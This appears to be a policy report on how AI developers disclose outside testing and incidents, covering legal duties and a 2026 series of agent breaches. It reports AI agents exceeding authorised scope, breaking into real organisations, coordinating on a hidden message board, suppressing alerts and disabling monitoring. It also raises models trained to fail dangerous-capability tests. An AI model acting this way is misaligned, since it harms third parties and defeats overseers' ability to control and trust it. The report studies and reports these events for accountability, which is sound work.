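OpenAI has the highest overall score in the first study and Anthropic has the highest in the second, but Anthropic ranks first on public disclosure in both. OpenAI's narrow overall lead in the first study comes from other commitments, such as supporting research on society's greatest challenges.

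Assessments conflict more sharply over Anthropic's outside testing. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks for red-teaming, while the AI Safety Index reports reviewers' criticism that the company had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Both can be right, because Wang and colleagues assessed whether Anthropic had documented any red-teaming by outsiders, while the reviewers considered how extensive and independent the outside work was. The reviewers were also looking at a later model, for which the index lists only one outside tester.

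Meta matches OpenAI on public reporting in the first study but is well behind it in the index. This is partly because the index's information-sharing area is much broader, and includes whether a company publishes rules for its model's behaviour and how it engages with regulation. More importantly for testing, one of the points Meta missed in the first study was for reporting on adversarial testing, which OpenAI did report.

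Google's scores depend heavily on when researchers assessed the company and what they measured. The first study closed less than three months before the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that model's late model card could not affect the score. Google also received credit in that study for disclosures that its own framework does not promise, which helps explain why SaferAI gave the framework a much lower mark for transparency.

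For an earlier assessment in MIT Technology Review in 2024, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä questioned the first seven signatories, and all but Inflection AI replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found that companies had made progress on technical measures such as red-teaming, but she found less evidence of progress on public reporting. In Wang and colleagues' own scoring, by contrast, the same seven companies did worse on red-teaming, with 12 of 21 points (57%), than on public reporting, with 37 of 49 (76%). Companies may have told a journalist about tests that they had not documented in public. The easy points for describing a model's capabilities and forbidden uses also raised the public reporting score.

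## Are breakthroughs and failures in testing reported promptly?

Most of these scores record whether a company disclosed something, and very few record when. Timing matters most when a model turns out to be far more capable than earlier ones, or when a test goes wrong and affects somebody outside the company. In 2026 companies announced several breakthroughs before releasing the model. Much of the delay in reporting failures came before the company knew anything had happened, but Google and OpenAI also waited weeks after they knew.

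### Does a company have to announce a breakthrough?

None of the six joint texts requires a company to announce a large jump in capability before it releases the model. The reports promised in July 2023 are due only for public releases, and none of the later texts sets an earlier deadline.

Anthropic's policy comes closest to requiring prompt reporting, with a 30-day deadline for analysing riskier internal models. But that deadline depends on the risks of sabotage and of automating research, so a jump in hacking ability alone would not obviously trigger it.

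### Who spoke first about the breakthroughs of 2026?

Anthropic itself announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, releasing it only to selected organisations. UK AISI published its results on the model's hacking abilities the same month. METR had evaluated an early version in March, so at least one outside body knew something of the model's abilities before the public did. Accidents can also disrupt a company's timing. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) recounts how a misconfigured content management system left nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal files open to anyone in late March.

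OpenAI gave more warning about Astra. According to Reuters, it said on 7 August that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It began releasing the model 27 days later, on 3 September. Other companies and governments could use those weeks to prepare, but OpenAI published the detailed results only on the day of release, in the system card. OpenAI's framework did not require the early warning, but the company was under unusual pressure because it had admitted, 17 days before the warning, that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

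On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Outsiders can therefore verify much of this breakthrough themselves, which is rarely possible with claims about hacking or biology. But none of the commitments calls for a safety report alongside the manuscripts, because the model is not public. Readers may therefore not learn whether it can also break into a computer network.

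The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The July 2023 commitments require a public report on testing only when a company releases a model, so a company that withholds a model because of poor test results does not have to report them. Yet other developers, who may be training similar models, would probably learn more from tests that stopped a release than from tests that allowed one.

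### What internal use hides

The public learned about one very capable OpenAI model only because the model had taken part in an attack on another company. OpenAI (2026) described it on 21 July as a "pre-release model" even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, the company clarified that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. If the agents had stayed inside their test environment, OpenAI could have said nothing about the model without breaking any joint commitment.

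It was not the only such model. OpenAI began training several research models in May and June that it did not intend for public release, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 19 July, agents running on another internal model regained administrator access to an OpenAI service. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, though OpenAI said in its technical report that the two models' later training differed. The report came out on 26 August, eight days before the Astra release began. A customer considering Astra would have wanted to know how a closely related model had behaved, and the promises about release reports don't clearly cover that information.

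### The test failures of 2026

During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into the systems of real organisations, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. The table shows when each company found out and who told the public. Dates for the Medicare portal, an Australian government website with statistics on health spending, are in Australian time.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found out | When it told those affected | When the public heard | Who disclosed it |
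|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, connected to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, except one it had not yet reached | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta | Unclear | Probably late July | Unclear | 5 August | Meta |
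| Google: three companies | May | End of July | Unclear | 18 September | Wall Street Journal, then Google |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |

Subtracting the dates separates late discovery from late disclosure. Meta's dates are too uncertain to include.

| Incident | From event to discovery | From discovery to telling those affected | From discovery to public disclosure |
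|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 2 days |
| Anthropic: three organisations | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| Google: three companies | 2 to 3 months | Unclear | About 7 weeks |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days |

Anthropic took a very long time to discover its incidents but then disclosed them quickly. Google also found out late, and then decided not to tell the public. OpenAI handled its two cases quite differently, although it was working on both in the same summer.

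### How OpenAI found and disclosed the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and asked whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to its own agents' activity. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement that day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

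Tom's Hardware counted ten days before OpenAI told Hugging Face. OpenAI's own timeline puts the delay at nine days, eight of which passed before the alert. Hugging Face's decision to disclose its break-in publicly probably shortened the delay, because OpenAI made the connection by exchanging information with Hugging Face, which it already knew had suffered a break-in.

The eight days flatter OpenAI, however, because its staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier:

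- In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.
- On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face.

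Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI says the people leading the response in early July did not know about the message board or understand what communication between agents meant. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a more critical New York Times account, which said that staff concerns about security went unheeded months before the attack.

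Both accounts could be true, since a team can raise a concern that never reaches the people able to act on it. This makes "discovery" harder to date than it appears in the table. OpenAI took about eight weeks to tell the public if discovery means the first time anyone at the company saw agents reaching the internet without permission, but one day if it means the moment when managers understood that their agents had attacked another company. A future commitment to report incidents promptly would have to specify whose knowledge counts as discovery.

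OpenAI was much faster to report an ordinary software flaw. On 6 July, the day after responders found the compromised service, OpenAI told the developer, JFrog, about the vulnerability that agents had used. Security teams have a well-established custom of warning the makers of faulty software, but no comparable custom for warning others that a model has misbehaved.

The first public account was quick but incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported that three days after it appeared, AI executives were demanding more detail, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI described the agents' message board at a security conference on 5 August and published the 37-page report on 26 August, 36 days after its first post. In the meantime, it added dated updates to the original post so readers could follow what had changed.

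The first post also appears to have been partly wrong. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that the models had tried to get the test's solutions, but METR later found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Prompt reporting is worth the risk of such mistakes. If companies had to wait until they fully understood an incident, the public would not have heard about OpenAI's role until late August.

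### What METR was allowed to investigate

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyze it.

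OpenAI had planned for two days, but it invited the investigators back twice after they questioned how it had compiled the data and noted gaps. The second time, it gave them a more complete set of transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts METR reviewed do date from 7 July or later. The investigation excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, their later break-in at OpenAI and the company's own response. METR therefore could not judge whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner, or whether it told Hugging Face as soon as it could. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

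OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text indicates otherwise. METR had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in a private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the rest.

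METR also changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments. Two months earlier, in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, it had said that OpenAI's review did not affect its tone. METR stands by its conclusions about the attack, and the finding that hundreds of agents attacked a company together does not seem to have been softened. But the wording is not a reliable guide to how harshly METR judged the incident.

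### One evaluator, several companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first post, and stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

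Anthropic attributes the breaches to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the test environments. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, and neither firm noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the tests as they ran, or reading the records more thoroughly, could have revealed the problem sooner. The evidence had been in its records since April, and it found all three incidents within about a day of starting to look, so the long delay came from not checking the records.

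Customers already had access to two of the three models involved, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, by mid-June. Anthropic had not yet found the breaches when it released these models, so it could not have reported them then. A system card that honestly reports everything the company knows can therefore go out of date when the company later discovers something that happened before release.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson declined to name the organisations. That is understandable while their systems may still be vulnerable, and one of them had not yet heard from Anthropic directly. But it prevents outsiders from asking them whether Anthropic's account is right. Anthropic promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript from one incident within a week and said it was discussing an independent review with METR.

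By mid-September Anthropic had reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). It did so after a researcher resigned, citing safety concerns, but the timing doesn't show that the resignation led to the disclosure.

Meta disclosed its own case on 5 August. It said the AI had not escaped from a secure testing space or carried out an advanced cyberattack. Because these statements cover what did not happen, they are much less useful to readers than Anthropic's description of each incident.

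Of the four companies, only Google decided not to tell the public. Irregular told Google at the end of July that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, after guessing a password or finding login details online. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. A spokesperson also said that Google had notified authorities, which would count as restricted sharing.

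Google gave two reasons for not disclosing the hacks publicly. It considered disclosure unnecessary because Gemini had done the companies no damage, The Irish Times reported in *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It also argued that its safety measures had worked, since Gemini stopped each time it identified the company as real. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* adds that Google made sure the three companies knew what had happened and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests.

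This is a fair argument that disclosure was not urgent, since the people who needed to act already knew, and Irregular said in September that it had fixed all the known problems weeks before. It is a weaker argument for not disclosing the incidents at all. Anthropic reported its three incidents together, including one in which the model also stopped by itself after recognising a real target. Google's models had gained access before they stopped, so the earlier safeguards had failed even though the last one worked. For seven weeks, anyone comparing the companies would have concluded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had a problem that Google did not.

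Google broke none of the joint commitments by staying silent, because none of them required it to publish an incident.

### The Medicare portal

In OpenAI's other case, an agent researching medical spending for an internal evaluation broke into the Australian government's Medicare portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. Many reports give the date as 18 June because it was still that day in the United States. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, almost certainly by mistake. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

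OpenAI emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. (Counting from the American date to the Australian one gives 84.) Its security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, so the delay divides as follows:

54 days at most before discovery + 29 days at least before notice = 83 days.

The first part is easier to excuse. OpenAI began reviewing billions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and found the breach during that review. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion either, and the government's inquiry will examine why its systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

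OpenAI explained the second part by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro reported in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to that attack, before it had done most of the investigation. It could have sent Services Australia a two-line warning in August and the details in September.

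The way OpenAI delivered the message caused further delay. OpenAI reported its own agent's break-in by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public at 2.42 a.m. The email was about a "security vulnerability", though it did say that an OpenAI model had read files on the server and created a small test file there. Staff found the email about 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox, and it was nine days before the prime minister's office heard.

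The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September after speaking to Sam Altman. He said the way OpenAI had notified the government was unacceptable and had taken "way too long". His own government took two weeks to tell the public after the email arrived, though it had some reason to wait, since officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on the technical details on 22 September. The released messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

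The damage was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said its agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. But Australians could have learned of the incident only from OpenAI or from officials it had told. The organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed their breaches either. Of the victims whose accounts are public, only Hugging Face detected the attack on its own.

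In the week before Albanese's announcement, OpenAI said it was introducing a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases where its models act without authorisation or evade oversight. It also revealed six other incidents. By then it had known about the Medicare breach for more than a month.

METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by large developers' agents, such as defying what a user wanted, escaping from a test or inventing results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. Its proposal would give those researchers access to the models and the training data, considerably more access than OpenAI gave METR in August.

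## Which of these disclosures does the law now require?

Google probably broke no AI law by staying silent about Gemini's break-ins. But legislators have made some of the voluntary promises mandatory, mostly those about what a company publishes when it releases a model. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027, although parts of the Illinois law start a year later. The European Union's AI Act has covered new general-purpose models since August 2025.

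The three state laws require a "transparency report" on each new frontier model, which a company can include in its system card. The EU relies more on reports to its regulator.

| Law | Must the company tell the public that outsiders tested the model? | Must it name them? | Must it publish findings? | Who can punish a false or missing statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes: how far third-party evaluators were involved | No | Yes: summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk | State attorney general |
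| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, as in California | No | Yes, as in California | State attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, as in California | No, but the audit report lists the people who did the audit | Yes, as in California, plus a redacted audit report | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act, through its Code of Practice | Not necessarily | No | A summary at most | European Commission |

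### California's SB 53

The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A small but unusually capable model could fall below this threshold. The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying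 out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control.

Unlike the joint commitments, SB 53 sets a deadline for the report on a new model. It defines deployment broadly, as making a model available to a third party for use. The only exception is for third parties who receive the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company therefore can't avoid the deadline by calling a release experimental or limiting it to a few customers. If the law had been in force in March 2025 and had covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google could not lawfully have waited 22 days to publish a model card.

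The clause on third-party evaluators requires companies to disclose that outsiders took part, but not to name them. The line "tested by external experts" on the invented Heron card probably falls short because it does not give the extent of the testing. "External experts tested the model for two days on chemistry" might be enough. A company that used no outside testers would presumably have to say so.

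SB 53 does not define "third-party evaluator", so it is less clear whether the term covers government testers. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to mention any testing of Astra by CAISI. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If CAISI's testing agreements are contracts and forbid a company from mentioning a test, the company could lawfully leave it out. Outsiders can't check whether this is the case because the agreements are unpublished.

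SB 53 requires a company to publish the results of assessments it makes under its own framework. An outsider's findings have to appear only if the outsider's test was part of such an assessment, so a company could summarise its own reassuring test and omit an outsider's worrying one. The attorney general might argue that the omission made the report misleading, since the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the ban does not apply to statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

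Companies can redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. These rules are stricter than Anthropic's own policy, which also allows redactions to comply with contracts.

### What California requires after a failure

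SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, covering deaths or injuries caused by theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

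The law almost certainly did not require OpenAI to report its break-in at the Medicare portal. If it had, the report would have been due on 27 August at the latest, 15 days after OpenAI's security team recorded the incident, and would have gone to California, not to Australia.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. Nobody was hurt, but agents used a hidden message board and broke out of a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not deception. A lawyer could argue that this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish annual figures from January 2027, but they will be anonymous and aggregated.

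Large developers also send the office a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential too, so California officials may know about a dangerous internal model long before the public does.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required transparency reports as identical to California's. The reports are due before or at deployment, and the act applies to developers who make their models available in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies can redact the reports on the same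 grounds as in California, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

New York's RAISE Act requires companies to publish little that California doesn't already require. The two states' laws differ more in enforcement and reporting deadlines. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and share enforcement against large developers with the attorney general. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. But legislators dropped third-party audits from the final version and reduced the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

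### Illinois' annual audits

A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 also required audits, starting in 2030. The delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law left audits out. Illinois is the first state to require them, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 7 July 2026.

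The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The White House Accord contains neither rule. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

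The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. It must also explain the auditor's methods, disclose conflicts of interest and list the people involved. The company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, but the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

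This goes well beyond the Accord, under which the auditor's findings can stay with a board committee. But the audit covers compliance with the act, so it need not include any testing of a model. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test in its framework without judging the quality of those tests. The report would list the auditors, but the company could still withhold the names of the outsiders who tested its models.

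The company also makes the redactions. State officials can ask for the report, but the act appears to entitle them, too, to only a redacted copy, although another clause suggests that they might hold an unredacted one.

Two smaller Illinois rules address problems with earlier disclosures. Companies must provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which should make models easier to compare, although the act does not require companies to use the same tests. The 72-hour limit for reporting an incident starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. California's limit starts at "discovering" the incident, a word that proved ambiguous in OpenAI's case. The Illinois wording would make it harder for a company to wait for a complete investigation before reporting, but it does not specify whose knowledge within the company counts.

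### The European Union

SB 53 requires public reports, whereas the EU AI Act requires disclosures directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Companies must comply with the EU act. They can show that they do by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or in another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

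The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Under the code, a company gives a detailed report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The public may get a summary but has no general right to the full report. This is in effect restricted sharing backed by law, since the AI Office could know who tested a model and what they found without European customers knowing either.

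The Commission has more power than UK AISI or CAISI, which depend on companies' cooperation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to a model and have a model recalled. A company that sends the AI Office a report with little detail therefore risks closer scrutiny.

Europeans can also read the California reports, because companies must post them on their websites. A company that sells the same model in both places therefore gains little secrecy from the EU's preference for confidential reports.

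### Which promises are now duties?

The state laws now require companies to keep, in part, the strongest promises they made in 2023 and 2024. The laws cover less of the newer promises, and the White House Accord remains non-binding.

| Voluntary promise | Legal position for large developers in the United States |
|---|---|
| Report on tests of each significant new model (White House, 2023) | Duty in California, for catastrophic risks |
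| Report on societal risks such as bias (White House, 2023) | Still voluntary under these laws |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | Duty in California |
| Explain changes to the approach (Seoul, 2024) | Duty in California: publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Explain how outsiders take part (Seoul, 2024) | Duty in California for each model, but without names |
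| Use an external auditor (White House Accord, 2026) | Duty in Illinois from 2028, with a published report |
| Publish findings in a standard format in a shared repository (Paris Call, 2026) | Still voluntary, though Illinois requires machine-readable summaries |

Outside testing of a model is still voluntary in all three states. California requires a company's framework to describe its approach to using third parties, but the company could describe an approach that hardly uses them. Companies also don't have to disclose which version outsiders tested, when or for how long they tested it, or whether its safeguards were on.

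### How a published promise becomes enforceable

A company can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty by putting it in its framework. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework. If the company breaks its own rules, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in this group, though penalties for several violations could add up. Illinois allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

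Whether a company writes "will" or "may" in its framework therefore has legal consequences. This gives companies a reason to promise less, although they must publicly explain any material change to a published framework.

The rule also applies only to the document that serves as the company's framework under SB 53. If Anthropic's California framework is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise made only in that policy might not be enforceable under the rule.

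Officials also have to find out when a company breaks its promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It does not list outside evaluators among those recipients, so it might not have helped the former OpenAI employees who believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with evaluators.

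Under consumer-protection law, a state can also sue a company for deceiving the public if it makes misleading public claims about its safety practices. This applies to claims in frameworks and elsewhere, including blog posts, system cards and responses to joint commitments. Such suits work best against false statements and are much less useful against a company that said nothing.

### California's case against OpenAI

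California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took this second route on 16 November 2026, when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by then.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. He calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes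 a statement in which he said the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents".

The case also shows how hard it can be for a state to obtain information. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If that is accurate, even an official with legal powers had received little more than OpenAI had already chosen to publish or tell others.

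No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, including its admission in October that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

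A victory for California would confirm that a company can be liable for what it tells the public about its testing, but it would not require OpenAI to name its outside testers or publish their findings. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, but over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida's Attorney General, for example, relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and accuses OpenAI of knowing that the chatbot was dangerous.

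## Should test results be published, and what can be inferred when a company says nothing?

The state laws let a company withhold much of what outside testers find, even when it has to summarise its own assessments. Testers and governments have good reasons to keep some of these findings private, but most of those reasons concern the details of a test. They are much weaker reasons for withholding the overall result, and weaker still for withholding the fact that a test took place. Disclosing that fact is useful because people can infer far more from a company's silence when they know it has something to report.

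### The case for withholding results

A published result can help an attacker. A transcript of a successful attack on a model's safeguards is close to a set of instructions, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed transcripts might reveal hazardous information. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system could also be sensitive to share. A criminal can use even a score alone to choose which model to pay for. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the secrecy around Executive Order 14409 but accepts that classifying the government's hacking benchmark stops adversaries from learning which exploits the government can and can't detect.

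Publishing a score is much less dangerous than publishing a transcript. Once a company has released a model, a skilled attacker can test it directly, so withholding the score mainly affects people without the time or skill to test it themselves, such as a hospital's IT manager. Before release, most attackers can't use the model. The argument for withholding results is strongest for a flaw that the company has not yet repaired.

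Some tests also depend on secrets. The answer key to a chemical weapons test, for example, could be as dangerous as anything the model writes. When it founded its institute, the UK government argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require access to very sensitive knowledge. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes that judging whether a score means real danger often requires highly sensitive information about how an attack would unfold and who might attempt it.

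A government can publish a test's conclusion while keeping its contents secret, but the US government has withheld much more than the test. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds under the executive order were classified but the framework for the testing was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

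The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies for the unclassified records, including the participants' names and the terms of their participation. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports the White House's position that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to stay secret. A spokesperson added that the records being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". The administration and the group reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. National security is a good reason to hide how the government measures hacking ability, but not to hide which companies take part.

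A third worry is that companies will stop volunteering for government tests if the results are published. A company that expects an embarrassing report may prefer no test, and the public would then lose both the report and any fixes that a private test might have prompted. The AI Security Institute describes outside testers as constructive partners whose feedback helps developers strengthen their safeguards, and that work depends on trust. METR and Redwood Research had this risk in mind when they wrote up the Hugging Face attack.

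There is little direct evidence that publication drives companies away. The closest is in a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, in which analysts said the executive order could affect release plans if companies feared that security officials would consider a model risky and slow its deployment. That concern is more about delay than publicity. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their relationships with the American centre after it published named reports on their models in 2024, and OpenAI later lobbied to preserve its power. But two reports are limited evidence of how much publication companies would tolerate.

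Finally, developers can train a model on a published test. The AI Safety Institute (2024) keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A low score on a test for dangerous abilities is reassuring, so a developer would gain by teaching the model to fail, rather than by raising its score as on most tests. The institute has said that people might manipulate future systems to fail particular evaluation tasks, which would make the systems look less capable than they are.

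This justifies withholding the questions but not the score. Testers can also release a few sample questions and keep the rest private, so readers can see what kind of ability the test measures.

### The case for publishing them

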